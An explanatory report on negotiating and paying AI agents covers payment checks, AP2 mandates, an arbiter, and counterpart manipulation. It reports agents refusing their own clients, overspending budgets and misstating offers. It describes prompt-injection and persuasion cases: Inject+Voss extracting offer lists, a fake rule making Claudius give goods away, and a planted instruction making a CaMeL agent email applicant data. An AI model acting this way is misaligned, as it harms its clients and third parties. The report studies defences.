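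Li and Shi wrote a prompt with seven rules to make agents more loyal, such as treating the counterpart as an adversarial stranger and declining without saying what is secret. Li works at Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills by phone. With these rules, Qwen3-32B's failure rate fell from 25% to 12%, but GPT-5-mini's rose from 44% to 76%. When Liu tried the prompt on Qwen3.5-9B, the agent committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%.

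The rules also made agents refuse their own clients. The hotel agent, for example, might decline to discuss the talks when the traveller asks for a summary. The agent refused in 9 of 12 such cases. After Li and Shi added a line to each message saying whether the reader is the client or a third party, it refused in 3. The prompt builder can add this line reliably because it has access to the channel each message came from.

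### Lost terms and mixed instructions

A prompt can also fail by leaving something out. Suppose the prompt builder includes only the last six messages. The agent sends message 1, and the hotel offers free late checkout in message 2. When the agent writes message 9, its prompt contains only messages 3 to 8, so the offer is missing. The agent may then offer to pay more to get late checkout, or accept a final deal that doesn't include it.

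Juneja and colleagues' agents are similarly limited, since they can read only the last two rounds of conversation and depend on their own notes for anything earlier. A note or summary can change a term, for instance by shortening "free cancellation until Thursday" to "free cancellation". The next prompt then contains a false statement that looks like an accurate record.

We have little direct evidence on how often summaries do this, but models do misstate terms in short negotiations. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that told its client the counterpart was offering $52 when the offer was $48. In Liu's test, where talks lasted at most ten turns, models sometimes asked the client to approve an amount the counterpart hadn't offered. Most models did this in up to 7% of negotiations, and one did it in 27%. Some of these may have been requests to approve a counteroffer. Summaries of longer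 talks are probably no more accurate.

The remedy is to store agreed and offered terms as data, outside the summary, and have the prompt builder insert all of them every turn. The car template helps by having a separate slot for the current offer, but its program also fills in any terms the model leaves out by copying them from the other side's last offer. Suppose the hotel has offered $950 with breakfast separate, and the agent answers "$930?", meaning with breakfast included. A program like this would record $930 without breakfast, and the client would pay $990 once breakfast is added. Copying is convenient when ten terms are open, but the agent should state the completed offer in full before anyone accepts it.

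Different parts of a prompt can also contradict each other. In the car study, the system prompt tells the agent to fight hard for its critical items, but the turn prompt tells it to converge towards a deal from turn 16 and to accept anything better than walking away from turn 31. For the hotel agent, that last instruction would mean accepting $999. If a prompt contained both a planner's order to hold at $930 and the instruction to converge, the generator might combine them into "we'd like $930, but we're flexible", which would suggest to the hotel that it could get a higher offer by waiting.

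Outdated limits cause the same kind of conflict. In 30% of Liu's situations, the client tightened the limit on the third turn, after the system prompt had already stated the old one. Of the agreements that followed, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. A prompt builder can prevent some of these errors by rebuilding the whole prompt from the client's current record each turn, so that the new limit replaces the old one instead of appearing after it. If two modules still send conflicting instructions, code should choose between them before either reaches the model.

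## What happens when the agent can use tools, sign and pay?

If the agent reveals its client's ceiling, the hotel can take most of the $90 bargaining zone. An agent that can also sign and pay may lose its client much more, for instance by sending $925 to the wrong account, so its developer needs checks on more than the price.

### Tools that inform and tools that commit

Some tools only give the agent information. A search tool finds hotels, a price feed lists current rates, and a calculator adds breakfast to the price of the room. Other tools let the agent commit the client by signing a contract, placing an order or paying. The agent can redo a bad search, but the client may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account.

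A tool's name doesn't always show whether calling it commits the client. A tool called "check availability" commits the client if it also reserves the room and the hotel charges for cancellations. The developer needs to know what each tool does before deciding which ones the model may call freely.

An agent can do a lot without committing anyone to a deal. Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* describes a sample shopping agent Anthropic published for developers. Much of the agent's work happens before payment, when it searches catalogues, plans purchases of several items and helps fill a cart.

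Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy in financial agents. An advisory agent only makes recommendations. A supervised agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits. A delegated agent acts on its own within a policy, and people periodically review its work. A fully autonomous agent has only broad goals and constraints, and nobody oversees individual transactions. A hotel agent that haggles and pays while its client is at work operates at one of the top two levels, so the client depends on code to stop a bad payment.

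### How "pay $925" can go wrong

Suppose the hotel has agreed to $925 with breakfast and free cancellation. To pay, the model writes a tool call that specifies the payment tool, amount, currency, payee and booking number. The program around the model checks that each field holds the right type of value and passes the call to the payment software. That software moves the money and returns a short result, such as "paid", which the program adds to the model's next prompt. The model has access only to its own request and the returned result, not to the client's account.

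The payment can depart from what the client wanted at several points:

| Fault | Hotel example | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | The tool expects cents and the model writes 925, so the hotel gets $9.25 | Code that converts every amount to one unit |
| Wrong payee | The $925 goes to an account named in a forged email | A list of approved payees that outside messages can't change |
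| Altered terms | The booking form makes the room non-refundable | Code that compares the form with the agreed terms |
| False tool output | The tool reports "failed" after paying, so the agent pays again | A payment identifier that prevents a second charge |

A $1,000 limit per payment stops none of these, because every payment in the table is below it. It would stop the opposite unit mistake, in which the tool expects dollars and the model writes 92500.

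Developers can easily enter a spending limit in the wrong unit when they use AP2, an open protocol for payments by AI agents that Google launched in 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines the limit on a single payment in whole cents, so a $1,000 limit is 100000. But the example next to that definition is 100.50, which looks like dollars. The definition of the limit on total spending gives no unit, and its example is 1000.00. A developer who follows the first example and enters 1000 to give the hotel client a $1,000 limit has authorised only $10, so the booking fails. A developer who assumes that the total is also in cents and enters 100000 may have authorised $100,000.

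A tool that only provides information can also cause a bad purchase if its result is false. If a price feed wrongly lists similar rooms at $1,200, the agent may accept $990 without haggling. The commitment check then approves the payment because the amount, payee and booking all match the deal the agent accepted.

### How often do agents overspend?

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents break spending limits that exist only in their prompts. A buyer agent and a seller agent negotiated the prices of real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's prompt set a budget and instructed the agent to reject any deal above it, and the seller's prompt ruled out sales below cost. After each round, GPT-4o extracted the latest price and judged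 whether the buyer had accepted. Negotiations that reached 30 rounds counted as rejections.

Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba each played both buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each pair bargained over 50 products at five budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations (9 × 9 × 50 × 5). If the hotel package had a retail price of $1,050 and a cost of $910, the five budgets would be $1,260 (20% above retail), $1,050, $980 (halfway between retail and cost), $910 and $728 (20% below cost). At $728 no reasonable deal exists, so the buyer should walk away.

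| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The two weakest models did worst in both roles, but o3 and o4-mini, which were among the best at getting a good price, exceeded the budget in nearly 3% of cases. These averages understate the risk for clients with little money, because models overspent only at the three budgets below the retail price. The figure for GPT-3.5 is uncertain, since the rate given in the paper's text is above 10%.

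All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer flagship models probably respect limits more reliably. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, the flagship models almost never agreed to a loss-making contract, although that task didn't involve a budget.

In Zhu's experiment, a buyer broke its budget by agreeing to a price above it in conversation, and no money moved. If the buyers had needed to pay through software that blocked payments above their budgets, none of these deals could have been completed. Comparing two numbers takes almost no computation, so even a failure rate as low as 0.36% doesn't justify leaving the comparison to a model.

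A budget limit does not prevent the other harmful deals that Zhu and colleagues found. When the budget was 20% above retail, some buyers paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid in this way. In the hotel example, an agent whose client set a $1,260 ceiling might pay $1,100 for a package listed at $1,050. A second rule against paying more than the public price would prevent this.

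Buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first offer they could afford. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points between budgets and was smallest for the largest budgets. Part of that gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy by getting a discount or exceeding its budget. Still, a client who wants good prices shouldn't give the agent a higher limit than it needs. A concession schedule that ends at the client's ceiling has a similar weakness, since a higher ceiling raises every offer after the first.

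Some weaker buyers instead kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until they ran out of rounds. This was most common with Qwen2.5-7B on a low budget. Code can end such talks by limiting the number of rounds, though in a real market another guest may have booked the room by then.

### What should the commitment check compare?

For the hotel booking, the check should confirm that the total with breakfast and taxes is at most $1,000, that the dates, room and cancellation terms are right, that the payee is the hotel, and that the agent hasn't already paid for this trip. If it can't confirm all of these, it should block the payment.

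The check should use the hotel's final booking form rather than the agent's summary of the deal, because the summary repeats any mistake the parser made, such as leaving out "breakfast is separate". TACTIC's code similarly checks the actual proposal before signing.

The hotel could still change the form between the check and the payment. To guard against this, the code can compute a hash of the form, a short string that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the text. The payment tool then blocks payment for a form with a different hash.

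The hotel and the client's bank can't see a check that runs inside the agent's software, so they have to trust the agent's claim that it has permission. A mandate partly solves this problem by recording what the client has authorised. It often carries a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can verify. With a mandate, the bank can also refuse a payment outside the client's limits, even if the agent's own check has failed.

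### An arbiter that sets the price

Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), by the company's chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, describes a demo in which both sides rely on an arbiter, a program that follows fixed rules, to set the binding price instead of a language model. The client's side creates a mandate with the product and a private price ceiling, which nobody can change afterwards. The client's agent can talk to hotels, but any prices it hears are only for information. When it asks the arbiter to open a negotiation, ordinary code on each hotel's side submits a sealed bid containing the hotel's price floor. The arbiter returns either a price or "no agreement". If the client approves an offer, the system places a hold on the money, confirms that the room is available and issues a receipt.

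The arbiter first takes the lower of the client's ceiling and the list price, called U. If the hotel's floor, S, is no higher than U, the arbiter chooses the price that gives the largest value of:

(U − price) × (price − S)

The two brackets are the client's gain and the hotel's gain, at least when the ceiling is below the list price. Cognizant's example uses the same three prices as our hotel package, so U is $1,000 and S is $910. At $925 the product is 75 × 15 = 1,125, and at $990 it is 10 × 80 = 800. It is highest at the midpoint, ($1,000 + $910) / 2 = $955, where it is 45 × 45 = 2,025 and each side gains $45. This rule is a simple case of the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. If the ceiling were $900, which is less than S, the arbiter would return "no agreement".

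The code guarantees that the price is within both submitted limits and no higher than the list price. The same inputs always give the same price, and neither side can change it by arguing. Under the arbiter, unlike under the planner's split-the-difference rule, the hotel gains nothing by inflating its list price. With a list price of $1,150, the result is still $955.

These guarantees depend on the limits being true, and the arbiter has no way to verify them. Each dollar that a party takes off or adds to its stated limit moves the price by 50 cents in its favour, provided that a deal is still possible. Suppose each side can state its real limit or exaggerate by $60:

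| | Hotel states $910 | Hotel states $970 |
|---|---|---|
| **Client states $1,000** | $955: client gains $45, hotel $45 | $985: client gains $15, hotel $75 |
| **Client states $940** | $925: client gains $75, hotel $15 | No deal |

If the hotel is honest, the client gains $30 by understating the ceiling, and the hotel has the same incentive to overstate its floor. If both exaggerate, they lose a deal worth $90. The parties therefore still bargain partly through the limits they choose to submit to the arbiter. Cognizant acknowledges that the rule has no safeguard against misreporting.

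The price also reveals each side's limit to the other. An honest client with a $1,000 ceiling who is offered $955 can double the offer and subtract $1,000 to find the hotel's $910 floor. The hotel can double it and subtract $910 to find the client's ceiling. For the next booking, the hotel could claim a floor of $999 and get $999.50.

An agent could also find the hotel's floor from offers that the client never accepts. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), which applies the arbiter to a demonstration hotel, describes a restriction on repeated negotiations for the same booking conditions. This prevents an agent from repeatedly lowering its stated ceiling for the same room and dates. But an honest client can work out the floor from one offer, and an agent could presumably learn something similar by asking about the following night.

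The arbiter only handles price, so it treats a refundable room and a non-refundable one as equal if both cost $955. It also has no information about whether the client wanted the trip. If the mandate contains the wrong week, the arbiter still sets a correct price for that week, and only the client can stop the booking, by refusing to approve it.

A client or hotel whose agent bargains well could do better without the arbiter's equal split. Under the concession schedules described earlier, the buyer that conceded slowly paid $938, while the one that conceded quickly paid $966. Both sides would also have to trust whoever runs the arbiter, because it holds both secret limits, and it would become a single point of failure. Cognizant reports no test results for the demo and calls it a minimum viable implementation.

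### Rules for messages between agents

Agents can also negotiate directly with each other. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Neither protocol defines a valid bargaining move. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes adding such rules to A2A messages and checking that agents follow them during the negotiation.

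For haggling, an agent can send an offer, an acceptance or a rejection, each with required fields. An acceptance must cite the offer it accepts. Turn numbers must go up by one, the deadline can't change, and an agent can't keep making offers that are worse for itself without giving a reason. A proxy, a program between the two agents, checks each message before delivery. If a message breaks a strict rule, the proxy returns it to the sender. It delivers suspicious messages with a warning label, and logs everything. The LLM-X gateway also checks each message's fields, but this proxy can compare a message with earlier ones.

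The researchers tested the rules on a task in which two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent gets 2 points per unit of A and 1 per unit of B, and the second has the opposite preferences. The best division gives each agent all of its preferred good, for 400 points in total. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300 points, or 75% of the maximum. Two small Llama models negotiated 30 times in each condition:

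| Model and condition | Ended in a deal | Average share of maximum, among deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, message rules | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rules and proxy | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, message rules | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
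| Llama 4 Scout, rules and proxy | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The message rules helped more than the proxy did. With Llama 4 Scout, the rules alone raised the average by about 7 points, and adding the proxy barely changed it. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that the proxy made results more consistent. The evidence for this is fairly convincing for Llama 3.1, though the message rules had made results more variable, and part of the proxy's improvement only undid that. For Llama 4 Scout, the drop in variation from 6.6 to 5.8 points could easily be chance in 30 trials.

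The improvement in completed deals is also smaller than it looks. The researchers read the three failed free conversations from Llama 3.1 and found that two had ended in agreement. In one, the agent wrote "ACCEPT" on the same line as the division, but the parser required it to be on a separate line. A required field for acceptance avoids this problem, which is useful even if the agents bargain no better.

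In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they agreed in only 1 of 24 attempts. The program gave the agents the same instructions in every condition, so the task couldn't have tested the rules anyway.

The proxy checks only whether a move is legal under the protocol, not whether it is good for the client. None of the published haggling rules compares an offer with a private limit. The proxy would deliver a $1,200 offer from the hotel agent as long as the message's fields and turn number were right, so the client's own commitment check is still necessary.

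A separate test used an auction that removes the incentive to lie about one's limit. Three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid. The bidder who valued the item at 90 couldn't lower the price by bidding less, since the price depended on someone else's bid, and bidding above 90 risked paying more than the item was worth to it. In that role, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 all 30 times. Llama 3.1 did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. It still won every time because no rival valued the item above 65, but a bid of 75 would have lost to a rival's bid of 80.

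A similar auction could fix the arbiter's incentive problem on the hotels' side. If three comparable hotels submit floors of $910, $940 and $970, the $910 hotel wins but receives $940, the second-lowest floor. The winner can't raise its own price by overstating its floor. The auction requires several hotels that the client considers interchangeable, and a model may still submit the wrong number, as Llama 3.1 did.

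### How payment protocols record what the client allowed

AP2 launched in 2025 with three mandates, for the client's intent, the cart and the payment. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. A checkout mandate authorises what the agent buys, and a payment mandate authorises how it pays. Each can be "open", setting limits for a future purchase, or "closed", approving one specific purchase.

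Suppose the traveller wants the agent to book without them. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate that lists acceptable packages and hotels, and an open payment mandate with a maximum of $1,000. A trusted screen shows both to the traveller, who approves and signs them, for example after a fingerprint check. AP2 requires this screen to run on ordinary code because a language model might misstate what the traveller is signing. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that nobody else can use them.

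Once the agent agrees on $925, the hotel sends a signed checkout with the items and the total. The agent then signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, each containing the hash of the hotel's checkout. It sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the service that supplies the means of payment, such as the client's digital wallet. The provider compares the $925 with the limits and issues a payment token for this purchase. The hotel compares the checkout with the limits on items and sellers before it charges the client, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

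When the client is available, the process is simpler. The trusted screen shows the finished checkout, and the client signs the closed mandates directly.

This design deals with several of the faults in the payment example. A list of allowed payees blocks the forged account. If the hotel changes its checkout after the agent has signed, the hashes no longer match. An agent can't reuse an open mandate for another checkout until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. AP2 requires developers to prevent the agent's language model from changing these receipts.

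The documentation treats every agent as a potential attacker because it assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in outside text. The mandate limits how much a manipulated agent can lose, but the hotel client could still pay the full $1,000 for a package that the hotel would have sold for $910.

AP2's predefined limits on a checkout cover only the merchant and the items. They can require a package with a certain product code, but they can't separately require free cancellation or breakfast. Developers can define new limits, but the merchant's software would need to support them. Until then, the agent's own code should compare the hotel's checkout with the agreed terms before it signs the closed mandates.

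Dividing the checks this way is also a weakness when the seller is dishonest or careless. The wallet checks the amount and the payee, but AP2 has the merchant check the items. The hotel therefore decides whether its own checkout matches what the client asked for. If it gets this wrong, the signed records may help the client in a dispute, but the payment has already gone through.

The payment mandate could reveal the client's price ceiling to the hotel. AP2 sends the mandate to the wallet, the card network and the merchant's payment processor, and the protocol allows a merchant to be its own processor. If a hotel that processes its own payments received the open mandate along with the payment token, it would learn that the client was willing to pay up to $1,000. The price of the current booking would already be settled, but the hotel could use this information when the client next books.

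A valid signature proves that someone approved the mandate, but not that the mandate matches what the client wanted. The agent drafts the text, and a client in a hurry may approve a mandate that names the wrong week. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports a related concern from the identity company iProov that an agent may have a valid passkey (a form of secure login) even though nobody has verified what the client wanted it to do. The industry hasn't settled what evidence to require or when to require it.

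AP2 isn't a finished industry standard either. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards, on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). The FIDO Alliance said that a working group would review AP2 and develop it further, along with Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard contributed and had developed with Google to work with AP2. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and PayPal, supported the 2025 launch, but that count doesn't measure how many payments use AP2.

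Card payments don't yet routinely carry a record of what the client authorised, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a framework for passing on this information and asked for comments by September 30. A bank that receives an ordinary card payment from the hotel agent may therefore see the $925 but not the client's $1,000 limit or the trip dates.

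Other companies are building their own systems. Ant International launched its Agentic Mobile Protocol in April 2026, and ten digital wallets, including Alipay and GCash, are adding it, according to The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa*. Ant, Visa and Mastercard have also started work on a common way to identify agents. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the aim is to simplify these payments for service providers, agent platforms and marketplaces. Knowing which agent is paying would help a bank recognise an impostor, but the bank would still need the client's mandate to tell whether that agent may spend $925 on this hotel.

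## How can the other party turn the agent against its client?

A mandate caps what the agent can spend, but the hotel can still influence what it pays within that cap. Outside text can manipulate any agent that reads it, and a negotiator is more exposed than most. An email assistant can discard a suspicious message and lose little, but the agent booking the room has to read the hotel's messages and reply to them. The hotel also has a motive to manipulate the agent, because it gains every extra dollar the agent agrees to pay.

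The agent can't protect itself by ignoring the hotel's claims, because some may be true. If the hotel says it has only two rooms left that week and it does, the agent has a good reason to offer more. Bargaining also takes several rounds, so the hotel can see how the agent reacts to one message and adjust the next.

### Obeying the hotel and misjudging the deal

In prompt injection, the model treats the hotel's text as an order from its client or developer. This can happen because the prompt builder joins the client's instructions and the hotel's messages into one text, and an LLM can't always distinguish the parts it should obey from the rest. With persuasion, false claims and anchoring, the model still works toward the client's goals but makes a worse decision.

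| What the hotel does | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hides an order to reveal the client's ceiling in its reply | The model carries out the hotel's order |
| Persuasion | Appeals to fairness or to a company rule | The model gives weight to a reason that shouldn't count |
| False claim | Reports that another guest has offered $980 | The model reasons correctly from a false fact |
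| Anchoring | Opens at $1,150 | The model's idea of a fair price goes up |

These attacks overlap, since a made-up company rule is also a false claim, but prompt injection needs a different defence from the other three. The hotel never has the right to give the agent orders, so a developer can try to build an agent that ignores them. The agent still has to consider and judge the hotel's prices and room descriptions, which are a legitimate part of the negotiation.

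### What an injected request obtained

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which unplanned prompt injection occurred. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated with one another 180,098 times over furniture prices, rental contracts and job terms. The organisers scored each agent on how much it got for itself, how much the two sides gained together, what impression it left on its counterpart, and how few messages it needed.

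One participant's agent, Inject+Voss, sent its counterparts a request that looked like a routine software instruction. It asked them to list the offers they planned to make, including the final one, and falsely assured them that the list would stay private. If a counterpart complied, Inject+Voss accepted the last offer on the list. Otherwise, it kept objecting until the counterpart had made the same offer five times in a row.

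In one negotiation that the paper prints, Inject+Voss was selling a used chair. The buyer could get a similar chair at a store for $120, and the seller could sell its chair back to a store for $40. The buyer opened at $100. After the injected request, it listed offers of $100, $110 and $120, and the seller took the $120. The buyer did no better than it would have at the store, while a deal at $100 would have saved it $20. The hotel agent would make the same mistake if it told the hotel every step of its concession schedule, including the last one at $1,000. As with the ceiling, its generator can't reveal steps that aren't in its prompt.

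Inject+Voss came second in the tournament for value claimed. It ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on its counterparts, which were also AI agents. That hurt its overall ranking, but it might not deter a real hotel from using the same tactics. The traveller would see a price within the ceiling and might never learn that the hotel had tricked the traveller's agent.

We can't tell how much the injection contributed to the agent's second place, because the agent also relied on repeated objections. Vaccaro and colleagues note that they didn't test such tactics systematically. They also ran the competition on one model, in February 2025, and current models may handle this request better. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, explains that people would probably recognise the request as inappropriate, whereas a model designed to follow instructions may comply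 unless its developers have built it to resist. In June 2026, Vaccaro still warned in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* that agents can be "easily tricked into revealing their private information."

Other agents did well in the tournament without any such trick. One, Therapist 2.0, was prompted to build rapport, ask a lot of questions and use whatever it learned to get a better price. In a printed example, it opened at $150 when selling the same chair. The buyer pointed out that the store charged $120, but then offered $125 and finally agreed to $126 with a free cushion. Unless the cushion was worth at least $6, the buyer should have gone to the store. The $150 opening probably raised the buyer's offers, much as the first price influenced the final price in the car-haggling study. Code that compared each offer with $120 would have caught the mistake.

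Across the tournament, warm agents did better than cold ones, mostly because they reached more deals. When talks ended in a deal, dominant agents claimed more of the value. Counterparts often walked away from an agent whose prompt told it to be ruthless. A seller that wants the client's money therefore has good reason to be pleasant, so tone is a poor guide to which counterparts are safe.

### The shop that stopped charging

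*We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) shows how far persuasion alone can sway an agent. In mid-November 2025, the newspaper let an Anthropic agent called Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. Claudius ordered the stock, set the prices and answered journalists on Slack. An earlier version, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ran a shop in Anthropic's office.

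Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut every price to zero, according to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025).

Barry gave a false reason for his demand in an ordinary chat message, and the agent acted on it. He didn't have to make the demand look like a message from the agent's own software. Like a false memory, a false reason could easily get past a filter that looks for hidden commands.

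The newsroom shut the shop down after three weeks. Futurism reports that a second agent acted as the shop's chief executive, but the shop still lost money. Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, puts the loss at more than $1,000, while the Journal's headline mentions hundreds of dollars. This was a stress test, and ordinary customers would presumably have tried fewer tricks on the agent, but a hotel has a stronger financial motive than a reporter.

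A minimum price in code would have kept the agent from giving the snacks away. A modular agent can also accept changes to its limits only through the client's own channel. If a hotel then cites a regulation, the agent replies politely, keeps its limits, and asks the client whether the regulation is real.

### Which tricks work on which models?

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) compared injection and persuasion directly in *Magentic Marketplace*. Their simulated market, built largely at Microsoft, has AI agents that shop for customers and others that sell for restaurants or building contractors. The researchers compared an honest business description with five manipulative ones, each using one tactic: invented awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, a simple injected instruction, or a stronger injection that claimed there was an emergency.

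Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, usually sending the manipulative business an average of less than one payment out of a possible three. The main exception was Gemini in the restaurant market, where the stronger injection raised the average to 1.6. The injections often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Invented awards and reviews also worked, especially on the two small models.

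Stronger models seem to resist both kinds of trick better. But the businesses used fixed texts, and a hotel that can revise its message after every reply would be a harder test. For instance, the planted memories that Yang and colleagues tested worked better after repeated rewriting.

A model that resists manipulation can still choose badly when no one is trying to manipulate it. In another test, the shopping agents took the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted manipulation best, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. Even in the most balanced case, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. A hotel could exploit this without lying, by answering faster than its competitors.

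Agents can serve their clients worse when they have more sellers to choose from. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the total benefit to consumers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and so received more poor offers early on. Ordinary code can counter this by holding all offers until a deadline and ranking them by total price before the planner chooses.

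### Following a hostile message through the agent

Suppose the hotel offers $960 with breakfast and adds a passage that imitates a notice from the agent's own software. The passage tells the agent to state its client's maximum and to send a deposit to a new account. A developer could stop it at several points:

| Stage | What the passage could do | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Get into the agent unnoticed | A filter that looks for embedded instructions |
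| Parser | Make the parsing model return false values | A schema limits the damage, and so does a parser with no tools or secrets |
| Memory | Resurface in later talks | Limits on what the hotel's text can update |
| Planner | Change the next move | A planner in code, or one that receives only checked fields |
| Generator | Get the ceiling into the reply | A prompt without the ceiling, and a check on outgoing messages |
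| Payment | Send money to the new account | The commitment check, with a protected list of payees |

The filter is the least dependable of these. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) groups it with other defences that generally rely on what a model has learned, such as marking outside text as untrusted or repeating the client's task after it. These defences are often easy to add to an existing agent but offer no hard guarantee. Filtering is even harder in bargaining, because asking the other side for its best offer is normal. The Inject+Voss request differed from an ordinary question mainly in its format and its false promise of privacy.

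The parser is a better place to stop the passage. Its model may be vulnerable to the passage, but its output might contain only a message type, a price and a breakfast field with three allowed values, none of which can hold an order to send a deposit. At worst, the passage would then make the parser output a wrong value, such as $860 instead of $960.

A free-text list of conditions can let the hidden instruction back in, and so can storing the hotel's original sentence next to the parsed fields. Both features help with unclear offers, but the prompt builder has to keep this text away from any model that plans or pays. A person can use the stored sentence to settle a question about breakfast, but a planning model that reads it may follow the hidden instruction.

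The generator is harder to isolate because it needs the hotel's latest message to write a natural reply. It should therefore have no access to secrets or payment tools. It could still write "we accept" or promise the deposit, so code should parse the agent's reply before sending it and check that it makes the move the planner chose.

### A planner that never reads the hotel's messages

The "Dual LLM" pattern, which Peters-Gill and colleagues credit to Willison, separates the model that reads outside text from the model that acts. The privileged model receives only trusted instructions and decides what to do. The quarantined model reads the outside text but can't use any tool that acts for the client.

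CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. The privileged model reads the client's request, but never the outside text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A layer of ordinary code runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever something needs reading. This layer also tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before every tool call.

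For the hotel agent, the program might do the following:

1. Send the next offer on the concession schedule.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the total price and the breakfast terms from the hotel's reply.
3. Go to step 4 if breakfast is included and the total is no higher than the next planned offer. Otherwise return to step 1, for at most ten rounds.
4. Compare the hotel's booking form with the recorded terms, then pay the account on the client's approved list.

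Only the quarantined model reads the hostile passage. That model might obey it, but can only return a false value. The program has no step that reveals the ceiling or pays a deposit, and the passage can't add one. The passage can still affect which existing step comes next. If the quarantined model returns $860 instead of $960, the program may go on to the booking, where code finds $960 on the hotel's form and stops.

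Security policies can also protect the values, for example by blocking any payment to an account number that came from the hotel's messages. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts the parts of a computer system that a program can reach. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still leak private data in a plausible email, whereas CaMeL can check where the data in that email came from.

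The design suits fixed tasks better than haggling. If the hotel offers a larger room for $20 more and the program has no step for that, the agent can ask the client, or code can pass a few checked fields to the privileged model so that it can write a new program. But the privileged model can't read the offer directly and reason about it, which is what makes an LLM useful in open-ended talks.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* also points out that programs in a Python-like language are hard to analyse in advance, so proving how information will flow through them is difficult. It recommends a simpler language with bounded loops and plain conditions. A ten-round concession schedule needs little beyond these features.

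### How much protection, and at what cost?

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents that use tools, and kept task performance comparable. That result is for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail when one CaMeL agent gives work to another.

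In one experiment, three agents running on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL, were asked to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled the planted text as untrusted, and their programs didn't change. But the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into a request to the third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction. Its privileged model read the planted text and added a step to its program that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

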